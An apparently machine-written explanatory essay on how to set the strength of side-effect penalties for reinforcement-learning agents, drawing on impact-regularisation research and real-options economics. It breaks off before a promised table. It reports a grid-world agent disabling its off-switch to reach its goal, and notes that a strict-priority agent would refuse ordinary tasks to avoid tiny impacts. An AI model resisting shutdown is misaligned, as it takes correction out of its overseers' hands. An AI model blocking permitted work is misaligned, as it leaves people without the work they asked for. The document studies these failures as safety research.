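# How information arrival rate and discounting should set the strength of option-preservation penalties

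## What the penalty protects and why an open option has value

An option-preservation penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when an action reduces or changes what the agent can still achieve afterwards. It is meant to discourage damage that nobody thought to forbid, such as a robot smashing a vase in its way. The penalty coefficient, λ, multiplies the penalty to set its weight against the task reward. At λ = 0 the agent ignores what it destroys, and at a high enough λ it does nothing. Designers usually find a value in between by trial and error.

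Economists have worked on a related problem since the 1970s. A government deciding whether to clear a wild valley, or a firm deciding whether to build a plant, is considering something it cannot undo while still unsure of the consequences. Waiting then has its own value, which depends on how fast the uncertainty resolves (the information arrival rate) and how heavily the decision maker discounts the future. The usual penalties for AI agents contain no term for the information arrival rate. Designers can either set the penalty coefficient from the behaviour they observe or derive it from what they expect to learn.

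### A correction that comes too late

The agents learn by reinforcement: they act, receive numerical rewards and adjust their behavior. Researchers model the setting as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent picks an action and collects a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.996, for example, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about two thirds as much as an immediate one.

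People leave things out when they write reward functions. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The reward function covers only speed, so an agent that optimises it will break the vase even if going round would add only a step or two.

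The designers will presumably notice and fix the reward function, but the vase stays broken. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore treats reward design as a game of many rounds. In each round, the designers supply or correct a reward function and the agent then optimises it. The aim is to limit regret over the whole game, meaning the reward lost as measured by the correct function. A trip to the wrong place loses a little reward once, but a broken vase loses reward in every later round if the correct function rewards keeping vases intact.

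*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models an agent that learns the true reward function only after some time t and until then has a probability distribution over candidates. The objective that solves this problem trades off expected true reward against the ability to optimise a range of possible reward functions later. An option-preservation penalty is a rough substitute for that ability, which the agent's task reward leaves out.

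### Measuring what an action closes off

Krakovna and colleagues give the general form of the penalty. At each step the agent receives

task reward − λ × (deviation of the new state from a baseline state),

with β in place of λ in their notation. The baseline needs some care. The starting state is an obvious candidate, but it works badly wherever the world changes by itself: in one of their toy environments, a penalty on departures from the starting state leads the agent to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted at all removes this problem and creates another. An agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction, and then puts the vase back, because the vase is broken in the comparison world. Krakovna's group and Turner's both favour a stepwise baseline,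 which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds a useful caution, that baselines in this literature measure impact and do not say how well an agent ought to perform.

Relative reachability is a penalty on the average loss in how easily the agent can reach states, compared with the baseline:

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

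Here R(x; y) is the expected value of g^N under the best policy, where N is the number of steps from x to y and g is a discount factor for reachability. With g = 1, it is the probability of ever reaching y from x. A robot that can stand in ten places in a room with one vase, whole or broken, has 20 possible states. It can reach all 20 while the vase is whole but only 10 once the vase is broken, so breaking it scores 0.5. With two vases there are 40 states. Breaking one vase puts 20 states out of reach, which scores 0.5, and breaking both puts 30 out of reach, which scores 0.75 (own calculation). Without discounting, a simpler measure that checks only whether the robot can return to the baseline state gives the maximum score of 1 whether it breaks one vase or a hundred.

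Attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks at goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and for each of them the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the largest discounted total it could still collect after taking action a in state s. The reward that Turner and colleagues give the agent is

R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| ÷ Σ Q_i(s, nothing)].

The division makes the penalty a proportion, so the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards cancel. Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals (a whole vase, a place by the window, a cup fetched from the shelf), each worth 10 if it does nothing this step. Breaking the vase reduces the value of the first goal to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the penalty is 10/30, or one third (own calculation).

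The absolute value in the formula means that AUP penalizes gains in attainable utility as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off would increase almost all of its attainable utilities by evading the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

None of the auxiliary goals has to be the correct one. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their small grid environments. They take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes together with the ability to pursue others. That is plausible for a crate wedged in a corner, which interferes with many goals at once, but less obvious for a loss that matters to only one goal, which a random set may miss.

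The coefficient λ has to be large enough to deter damage worth avoiding but small enough to allow damage that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If each task gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.996, a two-step detour around the vase reduces the discounted reward by 0.008. If breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each carry a penalty of one third before scaling by λ, any λ between about 0.024 and 3 makes the agent spare the vase and still cook (own calculation). This calculation does not include how soon anyone will find out whether the vase mattered.

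### Why waiting can beat a profitable act

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, added that missing element to the study of irreversible decisions. Michael Hanemann later restated their argument in simpler notation, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989) apply to a tract of wild land in *Option Value*. A planner can develop the land now or leave it. Development is permanent. Second-period benefits are uncertain today, but the planner will know them by the time that period begins.

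A planner who leaves the land alone can choose the better use after learning the facts, so the value of waiting is the average of the best outcome in each case. A planner who ignores the coming information would instead value each use at its average outcome and take the highest. By Jensen's inequality, this figure is never higher than the value of waiting. The difference is the quasi-option value, which is the extra value of postponing an irreversible act because information will arrive before the later decision. It does not depend on risk aversion.

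Fisher and Hanemann use partly hypothetical numbers for a real perennial wild relative of corn, found in a remote mountain range in Mexico, that breeders might turn into a cheaper crop. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the habitat and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option value is still $0.328 billion, because in some cases preservation turns out to be worth more and the planner would want to be able to choose it. Developing now is right only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

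Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) works through the full arithmetic of an example that Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) had used with costs and prices half as large. A firm can build a factory for 1,600, which it cannot recover. The factory makes one unit a year, forever, at no running cost. A unit sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will change to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

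Building now brings in 200 at once and then an average of 200 a year, a stream worth 200/0.1 = 2,000 today. Subtracting the 1,600 cost leaves 600, so under the textbook rule the firm should build. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has an even chance of paying 1,600 next year (1,455 in today's money) for a stream worth 3,000 today. Waiting is therefore worth half the difference, or about 773. The firm gives up this year's sale but still comes out ahead, because it avoids owning a factory if the price falls.

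### What the right charge for acting contains

The 773 comes from two sources. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates them by asking what postponement would be worth to a firm that expects to learn nothing. That firm could still commit today to building next year, whatever the price. This plan pays 2,000 − 1,455, or about 545.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Never build | 0 |
| Build now | 600 |
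| Build next year, whatever the price | 545 |
| Build next year only if the price rises | 773 |

The simple option value is the value of being able to act later even if nothing is learned meanwhile, here 545 − 0. The quasi-option value is what learning adds, about 227 (own calculation, from Traeger's definitions). A second calculation gives the same figure. If the price falls, a factory built next year costs 1,455 in today's money and earns 1,000, so a firm that learns of the fall before building avoids a loss of 455. The price has an even chance of falling, which makes learning worth half of 455, or about 227.

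Traeger proves that acting now is strictly better only if the net present value exceeds the sum of the two option values. In the factory example, the net present value is 600 and the sum is 773, so the firm should wait. Charging that sum for building now would also lead a naive firm, which only compares building now with never building, to the right choice. If the charge were the quasi-option value alone, the firm would calculate 600 − 227 = 373 and build. With the full charge, it would calculate 600 − 773 = −173 and not build.

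Traeger shows that quasi-option value differs from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, although Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two were formally equivalent. Dixit and Pindyck's option value for the factory is 773 − 600, or about 173, because it includes only the net gain from waiting over the best plan that ignores the possibility of waiting.

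The correct charge also depends on what the decision maker already takes into account. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe Arrow and Fisher's concept as a shadow tax on development. In their comparison, the planner who waits is already free to develop later, so a charge equal to the quasi-option value is enough. A firm that values building now at 600 and waiting at 545 will wait if it is charged 227 for building now, because the charge lowers the value of building now to 373.

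An agent that maximises discounted reward resembles this planner more than it resembles the now-or-never firm. Its estimate of the value of doing nothing already includes the reward from acting a step later, but it assumes that its reward function will never change. Penalising such an agent by the full sum would count the simple option value twice. If no news were coming, the agent should build now, because building is worth 600 and waiting is worth 545. A penalty of 545 would reduce the value of building to 55, so the agent would put it off year after year (own calculation). The full sum is therefore the right correction to a bare net present value, but a plan that already includes acting later should be corrected only by the quasi-option value.

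Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, calls the charge a quasi-option tax to distinguish it from quasi-option value. The two are equal in an all-or-nothing choice like the factory. When the decision maker can choose how much to develop, the tax applies to each further unit and equals the expected present value of the later loss in cases where the decision maker would want to undo the act. A designer would want λ times the penalty to be close to this amount. The penalty formulas measure what the act closes off, but not the chance that someone will later want it back or the chance of finding out in time.

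Fisher and Hanemann agree with an earlier critic, A. Myrick Freeman, that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured decision analysis and cannot be a separate input to it. Anyone who can compute it exactly has already solved the decision problem and doesn't need a penalty. A penalty helps designers who cannot do the full analysis, and they will have to approximate the value.

### When the news may not come

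In the factory example the news is certain to arrive within a year. Suppose instead that the firm learns the lasting price before next year's decision only with probability p, and otherwise has to go on the average of 200. Waiting is then worth 545 + 227p, and it beats building now when

p > (600 − 545) / 227, or about 24% (own calculation).

Delay costs the firm 55 and gives it a chance p of news worth 227. Waiting is worth 568 at p = 10%, so the firm should build, and 659 at p = 50%, so it should hold off. The threshold stays at 24% if the firm can keep waiting with the same chance of news each year, because at the threshold it is indifferent between building and waiting in every year without news. At p = 0 the firm has no reason to delay. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that putting off a decision gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

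All of this assumes that the information arrives whether or not the firm builds. Fisher and Hanemann give offshore oil as a counterexample, where drilling may be the only way to learn what is there, and the prospect of learning is a reason to do some development now. They think such cases are less typical of environmental decisions. Research on a plant's medicinal uses, for instance, does not require clearing its habitat.

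The right decision changes between p = 10% and p = 50%, although the factory, its cost and the options that building it destroys stay the same. With a fixed λ, a penalty that measures only those options would be equally large in both cases, so the agent would make the same choice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes λ in AUP as fixed for a given implementation. Turner and colleagues suggest reading it, loosely, as the designer's belief about how far the reward function might be wrong. But two designers who agree on that may still need different values of λ if one expects to discover the mistake tomorrow and the other in ten years.

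## Setting the coefficient by watching what the agent does

The most direct way to choose λ is to watch the agent. Designers start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, lower it in steps, and stop when the agent does useful work without visible damage. They never have to estimate how fast anyone will learn the true objective.

The case for setting the coefficient by watching the agent is that designers don't know enough to calculate it. To calculate the right penalty for breaking a vase, they would need a list of objectives that might turn out to be correct, a probability for each, and the chance of finding out in time. But they need the penalty because they forgot the vase. If they had been able to list vases as something that might matter and assign that a probability, they could have put vases into the reward function. Turner and colleagues use randomly drawn auxiliary goals,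 which suit their purpose because they make no assumption about what kind of mistake the designers have made, whereas deriving the coefficient from a model of the mistake would reintroduce such an assumption.

Designers who tune λ by watching the agent's behaviour also don't have to calculate the conversion between penalty units and reward units. If they multiply every task reward by ten, the agent's preferences among tasks stay the same, but the penalty counts for a tenth as much. Turner and colleagues prove that λ must also rise tenfold to keep the agent's best policy the same. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that λ generally has to make this conversion as well as set the degree of caution.

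Starting with a high λ also limits the harm from early mistakes. An idle agent leaves some work undone, whereas an agent with too low a λ may break something. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that is not conservative enough.

Their reading of λ as the designer's belief about how far the reward is misspecified fits this approach. They compare λ to the regularisation parameter in supervised learning, which limits how closely a model may fit its training data. Lindner and colleagues mention a Bayesian version, in which the penalty encodes prior knowledge and λ controls how far the agent may move away from it. A designer can use this reading to decide whether to raise or lower λ, but not to choose its exact value. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 10% chance that a broken vase will matter. The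 expected loss is 0.1 if the vase is worth 1 and 5 if it is worth 50, although the belief is the same in both cases (own calculation). The tenfold change of units also changes λ without changing anyone's belief. The designer therefore needs another way to choose the value, and in the published experiments it was chosen by trial.

### The values that experimenters chose

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In four, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earns 1 for rescuing a vase. Each world also contains one possible side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. If the agent caused it, the experimenters subtracted 2 from a score the agent never saw. They used a default λ of 0.67, then varied λ, γ and the number of auxiliary goals.

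In the crate world, the side effect returned when λ was small, and the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1. The failure above 1 follows from the division in the AUP penalty. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and all its attainable utilities drop to zero. The change then equals the total it is divided by, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal. This reward is 0.33 at the default setting. At λ = 1.2 it would be −0.2, so the agent does better by staying away.

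The upper end of the useful range therefore depends on the goal reward and the rule that ends the episode. With a goal reward of 10, the upper end would have been 10 (own calculation).

The right λ also depends on how the agent computes the penalty. In one of the five worlds, the agent will be shut down within two steps unless it disables an off-switch, and it can reach the goal only by disabling it. An AUP agent that learned by trial and error disabled the switch at the default λ and left it alone only when λ was above 1, presumably because the goal was then no longer worth reaching. A version with a perfect model of the world, which looked nine steps ahead, passed all five tests at λ = 0.67.

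Krakovna and colleagues tuned the coefficient separately for each penalty in each of their toy environments. They tried eight values (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300) and kept the one with the highest average performance over the last 100 of 10,000 episodes. Their goal rewards were 50 instead of 1, which may explain why they tried such high values. They measured performance with a score, hidden from the agent, that reflected what the designers really wanted, including the absence of side effects.

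This is a fair way to compare penalties, because each is judged at its best coefficient. It is weaker evidence that designers can find λ by observation, because the score already counts the harm that real designers would have overlooked. Tuning the coefficient was also not enough for the simpler measure that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state. In a world where the agent has to push a box out of its way, that measure scored zero with every choice of baseline, even at the best of the eight coefficients.

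Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a much larger test world on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red ones. Green patterns earn nothing and are easy to wreck. The penalty was λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. This measures change rather than lost options, but the results across different values of λ are still informative. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents at several values and ran them ten times on each of 100 fixed levels per task. Each entry below gives the agent's performance on the task, then the damage to green patterns, both as a share of the maximum.

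| λ | Building, static world | Removing, static world | Building, random growth | Removing, random growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.10 | – | – |

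Results varied a lot between plays, with standard deviations often about as large as the damage figures, so small differences between rows mean little. Wainwright and Eckersley judged λ = 1.0 a good compromise for the two static tasks. In the static building task, it reduced damage by 40% and performance by about an eighth. But in the removal task with random growth, the same value reduced performance by more than half. In another task, where the agent only had to find the exit, even λ = 0.1 was too much, because the share of levels completed fell from 64% to 6.7% and damage did not fall.

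A higher λ could increase damage. In the removal task with random growth, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased the disturbance of the randomly growing yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. This happened because the starting-state baseline penalized any departure from the starting state, so the agent destroyed new growth. A designer watching only the green patterns would have seen an improvement.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran AUP in the same game with a single auxiliary goal. They raised λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 over the last 3.9 million of 5 million training steps. Starting with a low λ lets the agent learn the task first. If the penalty is too strong too early, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and avoids the penalty by doing nothing.

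They tuned their settings on one easy building task and used them unchanged on three others. Compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, the AUP agent did 28% as much damage on the tuning task, 39% on a building task with random growth, 63% on a harder static one and about three quarters as much on a removal task. This is the best evidence here for the first position, because a coefficient found by trial on one task also reduced damage, though unevenly, on others in the same game. On the tuning task they also tried final λ values of 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent was more conservative at 0.5, and it stopped moving as λ rose further. These values of λ are not comparable with the 0.67 used in the grid worlds, because the SafeLife version does not divide the penalty by what the agent could attain by doing nothing.

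The advice to start high applies to a series of agents, each trained and tested at its own λ, while a rising schedule increases λ within one training run, so the two don't conflict in a simulator. But if an agent learned in a real house under a rising schedule, the penalty would be weakest when the agent knew the least. In their SafeLife work, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP shapes only the policy the agent learns, so the agent can still make harmful mistakes during training.

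### How narrow the useful range can be

Well before these experiments, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, thought it unsafe to start with a high coefficient, μ, and lower it when the AI may become very powerful. Designers have little idea what μ should be, so they also have little idea how fast to lower it. They might lower it a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and enter the dangerous one with the next step. Lindner and colleagues add that tuning with a fixed step size might always skip the safe range, and that other common tuning procedures have the same problem.

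How likely this is depends on the width of the range. The coefficient must be higher than the gain from the harmful act divided by its penalty, or the agent will do harm. It must be lower than the gain from the useful act divided by its penalty, or the agent won't do its job. For the vase and the omelette in the earlier example, these limits were 0.024 and 3. A designer who starts at 100 and keeps halving gets to 3.125, where the agent still refuses to break eggs, and then to 1.56, where it cooks and spares the vase. If the way round the vase were so long that the agent lost 0.9 of the reward by taking it, instead of 0.008, the range would shrink to between 2.7 and 3, and the same halving would take the agent straight from refusing to cook to breaking the vase (own calculation).

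Steps of 5% would have landed inside even this range. But the designer doesn't know in advance that the steps need to be so small, and each one requires another round of training and testing. The range also narrows as harmful shortcuts become more profitable. More capable agents will presumably find more profitable shortcuts, so a step size that worked for one agent may be too coarse for its successor.

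Sometimes no value of λ makes the agent both useful and safe. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions produce harmless waste and others toxic waste. If the toxic reaction produces less waste by mass, it incurs a smaller penalty. A high λ stops the plant from running, and at any λ low enough for it to run, it may release toxic waste. The exit-finding task in SafeLife came close to this in practice. The agent was useful but destructive at λ = 0, and at 0.1, the next value tested, it was mostly useless and just as destructive.

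Armstrong and Levinstein regard the possibility of an empty range as the method's central failure. News that a powerful AI had done anything at all might affect economic policy or the later development of AI in ways that the AI could predict. It would then have to do nothing or accept a large impact. This argument applies most strongly to penalties on any change to the world. It probably applies less to AUP, since most such changes would leave the agent about as able to pursue its auxiliary goals as before.

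### A limit on harm instead of a price

Designers may find it easier to state how much harm they would accept than to put a price on it. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected reward subject to a limit on its expected total cost, where cost is whatever the designers count as harm. A standard method from calculus, due to Lagrange, turns this into a problem with a penalty:

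maximise reward − λ × (cost − limit).

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. At the right λ, as Lindner and colleagues note, the penalised problem and the constrained one have the same solution. The designer chooses the limit and an algorithm searches for the λ that goes with it, usually by repeating

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (measured cost − limit)),

where η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ in this role as a learned price, which rises while costs are over budget and can fall once the agent is safely conservative.

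This solves the problem of units, because if designers double every task reward, the limit stays where it is and the algorithm finds a λ twice as high. It also helps when tasks differ. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated tasks. The largest usable value, up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned at λ = 0, was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. A self-adjusting multiplier peaked on average between a quarter and a half of the largest usable value, usually within the first three episodes, and then declined slowly. The costs in these tasks were not losses of options, but a designer could use relative reachability or AUP as the cost in the same way.

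The agent keeps acting while λ is being adjusted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that λ can oscillate and that the agent will violate the limit if λ reacts too slowly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering that estimates and compensates for disturbances. It reports less oscillation, though so far only in simulated environments.

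Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, object that the plain Lagrangian method offers neither theoretical nor empirical guarantees that the agent will respect the limit. In their version the agent keeps track of the cost it has run up so far and pays a penalty only on runs that exceed the limit. They prove that the best policy then respects the limit on expected cost whenever

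λ ≥ (best reward with no limit − best reward if no run may exceed the limit) ÷ slack.

The slack is the limit minus the largest expected cost that any policy can incur on runs that stay within the limit. If the two rewards are 10 and 8 and the slack is 0.5, any λ of at least (10 − 8) / 0.5 = 4 will do. To keep the chance of exceeding a limit of 1 below 1%, a second theorem divides the same difference in rewards by 0.01 × 1, which gives 200 (own calculation). These formulas replace tuning with a calculation, but they derive λ from a known cost function, not from expected learning. In practice, Jiang and colleagues still tune λ. Their algorithm starts with an initial λ, cuts it by 5% whenever the highest cost in recent episodes is within the limit, and stops at a floor.

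Choosing the limit can be as hard as choosing the coefficient. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid making the omelette, however large the reward. A limit on expected damage is less strict, but it may be too lenient for irreversible losses. If the limit is 0.01 vases per run, an agent that breaks the vase in one run out of a hundred complies, even though someone who owns only one vase could lose it permanently.

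### Raising the coefficient after each loss

A related rule adjusts λ while the agent is at work. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, have the agent act, observe a loss between 0 and 1, and then set

next λ = λ + η × (loss − ε),

where ε is the average loss that the designers will tolerate. (The sign is reversed in their proofs, where a larger λ means bolder decisions.) With η = 1 and ε = 0.05, a full loss raises λ by 0.95 and every step without a loss lowers it by 0.05, so 19 quiet steps cancel one loss (own calculation).

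The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. Over T steps, the average loss equals

ε + (final λ − starting λ) ÷ (ηT).

The second term vanishes over time unless λ keeps climbing. Lekeufack and colleagues rule that out by assuming that some safe level exists: if λ stays at or above it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no more than ε. The average loss over T steps is then at most

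ε + [(safe level − starting λ) ÷ η + K] ÷ T.

This requires no assumptions about how the world works except that a safe level exists, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the events. If the agent's penalty measures distance from doing nothing, a high enough λ is safe as long as doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues give driving on a highway as a case where doing nothing is harmful.

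Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from drone footage. λ set how much weight the robot gave to keeping away from people. The robot avoided collisions as long as η was high enough for it to adapt quickly to people nearby, but it hit them when η was close to zero. Designers who use the rule therefore have to find η instead of finding λ by trial. Overman and Bayati apply a rule of this kind to a penalty modelled on AUP.

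If a simulator or past cases are available, Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a way to calibrate λ beforehand. The designer computes the loss each λ would have produced in n cases and picks the least cautious λ whose average loss is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. The expected loss in the next case is then at most ε, provided the new case is like the old ones and more caution never increases the loss. This adds a stopping rule to the procedure of starting with a high λ and lowering it. The calibration needs at least (1 − ε)/ε cases, which is 99 for a tolerance of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million (own calculation).

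### Ranking objectives instead of weighing them

Another way to handle the difficulty of finding λ is to make it so large that its exact value no longer matters. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) does this for an agent meant to be corrigible (to accept correction and shutdown). The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid impact, and do the task. The impact objective is a version of AUP for agents that cannot see the whole state of the world.

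The agent still maximises a weighted sum, but the weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. If the task is worth between −B and B, the agent can gain at most 2B on it by causing an impact. If the smallest impact penalty it can incur is c, the impact weight must be more than 2B/c times the task weight. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, the ratio has to exceed 200 (own calculation). Ratios of 300 and 3,000 give the same ranking, so the designer doesn't need to tune the ratio precisely.

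The required ratio grows without limit as c approaches zero. Nayebi suggests either rounding every impact up to a multiple of some fixed unit or ignoring impacts below a margin. The designer then has to choose the unit or the margin, and the margin determines how much damage the agent may do without penalty. Without a margin, the agent will give up any amount of task reward to avoid the smallest measurable impact, so it will refuse even an ordinary task if doing it uses up something an auxiliary goal needs.

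### Feedback that comes after the loss

All of these methods except strict priority learn from harm that has already happened. This is no obstacle in a simulator, where Krakovna and colleagues could let an agent ruin its environment in thousands of episodes because each new episode restored everything. But the simulator has to contain the object at risk, such as a vase, and someone has to count breaking it as a loss. Calibration on past cases has the same requirement. Tuning by observation was meant for designers who cannot list what might matter, but they still need such a list to use it here.

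Outside a simulator, the update rules themselves are a problem. As long as nothing goes wrong, the conformal rule lowers λ by ηε at every step. If losses are all-or-nothing, the rule can locate the safe level only after λ has fallen below it and a loss has occurred. With η = 1 and ε = 0.05 again, a starting λ of 0, a safe level of 10 and K = 5, the guarantee allows up to 20 full losses in the first 100 steps and 65 in the first 1,000 (own calculation). That may be acceptable for failed deliveries, but hardly for broken vases, and not at all for the loss of anything unique.

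Setting ε to zero does not help much. λ then never falls, so an agent that starts above the safe level causes no losses but stays as cautious as it began. An agent that starts at 0 may cause 10 full losses before λ reaches the safe level of 10 (own calculation). The Lagrangian rule behaves similarly, because it lowers λ whenever the measured cost is under the limit.

Discovering damage late makes the problem worse. If the owner finds the broken vase 100 steps later, the rule will have counted those steps as free of loss and lowered λ by another 5 (own calculation), and the agent may have broken more vases. The results of these methods therefore also depend on how soon people discover the damage, although the formulas contain no term for this.

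Counting near misses as losses partly solves this problem. The pedestrian robot's loss depended on its distance from the nearest person, so λ could rise before anyone was hurt. A household robot could likewise incur a loss for passing close to a vase, but only if its designers had thought of vases, or of some warning sign that covers them.

Under strict priority, Nayebi's agent asks before it acts, so people can correct it before it breaks the vase instead of having to learn from the loss. This works if the person who approves the action knows what is at stake. Nayebi's proof that people benefit on balance assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever the available information makes shutdown the better choice, and an overseer who has also forgotten the vase would approve the shortcut. The impact objective would still protect the vase, but it would protect the eggs just as strongly,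 even if the designers were sure to learn by the next morning which of the two mattered.

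## Deriving the coefficient from the chance of learning the true objective

Suppose a household robot's owner goes through its mistakes every evening. If the robot breaks a vase this morning, it will learn tonight whether the vase mattered, but too late to do anything about it. If it goes around the vase, it can use what it learns tonight to decide whether to keep avoiding the vase or start taking the shortcut. Without the evening review, it would never find out whether the vase mattered. It might still avoid the vase because vases probably matter, but it would gain nothing by keeping the choice open.

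On the second view of the coefficient, an option-preservation penalty is a proxy for the value of being able to act on what the agent will learn. Its weight should therefore depend on when the agent is likely to learn it.

This partly answers the objection that designers don't know enough to calculate λ. A designer who forgot about the vase can't assign it a value, but may know that the owner checks the robot's work once a day. A derived coefficient is also available before anything breaks, whereas the rules that adjust λ during use raise it only after a loss. If the owner switches from daily to monthly checks, the designer can recalculate λ without waiting to see what the robot breaks.

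### The delayed specification game

Alexander Turner, Aseem Saxena and Prasad Tadepalli formalized this idea in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. Their delayed specification game has two players, a human and an AI assistant. Both see the state of the world, but only the human knows which candidate reward function is the true one. At a random step, the human reveals it completely in a single message. The assistant cannot learn about it in any other way, and its actions do not affect when the message comes.

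Once the message has arrived, the assistant only has to maximise a known reward, so the open question is how it should behave before then. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli compare the waiting assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who can wait somewhere within quick reach of a range of likely customers, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of possible orders.

Their Theorem 2.7 splits the value of any such behaviour into two parts. Let R̄(s) be the reward in state s averaged over the candidate reward functions, and let t be the step at which the message comes. Then

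value = (1 − γ) × expected[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^t R̄(s_t)] + expected[γ^(t+1) × POWER(s_t)].

The factor 1 − γ converts a discounted total into the scale of a single step's reward. POWER measures how well an agent standing in state s could do from the next step on if it knew the true reward function, averaged over the candidates:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)],

where V_R(s) is the largest discounted total of R that the agent can collect from s. The assistant should therefore trade the average reward it collects before the message against its ability to pursue whatever the message turns out to ask for.

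If the average reward R̄ is the same in every state, only POWER matters. Only R̄ matters if POWER is the same in every state, or in the limit as the expected wait for the message grows without bound.

The theorem holds for any distribution of arrival times, so designers still have to choose one. If they know only the average wait, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli recommend giving the message the same chance p of arriving at every step, with p equal to one divided by the average wait. Of all distributions with that average, this one requires the fewest further assumptions. It is also memoryless, so fifty steps without a message don't change how much longer the assistant should expect to wait. One fixed policy is therefore best until the message arrives, and standard methods can find it efficiently, whereas problems with hidden information are generally far harder to solve.

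### From the chance of learning to a weight

A constant p also makes it possible to calculate the weight by hand. Let A(s) be the average attainable value in state s, meaning V_R(s) averaged over the candidate reward functions. Let W(s) be the value of being in s while the agent is still waiting for the news. The agent collects R̄(s) and moves to the next state, s′. There the news either arrives, with probability p, or doesn't. So

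W(s) = R̄(s) + γ × [p × A(s′) + (1 − p) × W(s′)].

The same equation holds for W(s′), and for the state after that. Substituting it repeatedly gives

W(s₀) = R̄(s₀) + γ(1 − p)R̄(s₁) + γ²(1 − p)²R̄(s₂) + …
+ γp × [A(s₁) + γ(1 − p)A(s₂) + γ²(1 − p)²A(s₃) + …].

Now suppose that an act lowers A by the same amount L in every later state and changes nothing else. W falls by γpL × [1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + …]. Summing the geometric series gives

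fall in W = L × γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The fraction is the weight on a permanent loss of attainable value. It equals the average of γ^t over all possible arrival times t, which is what one unit of reward delivered together with the news is worth today. For γ = 0.99 (own calculation):

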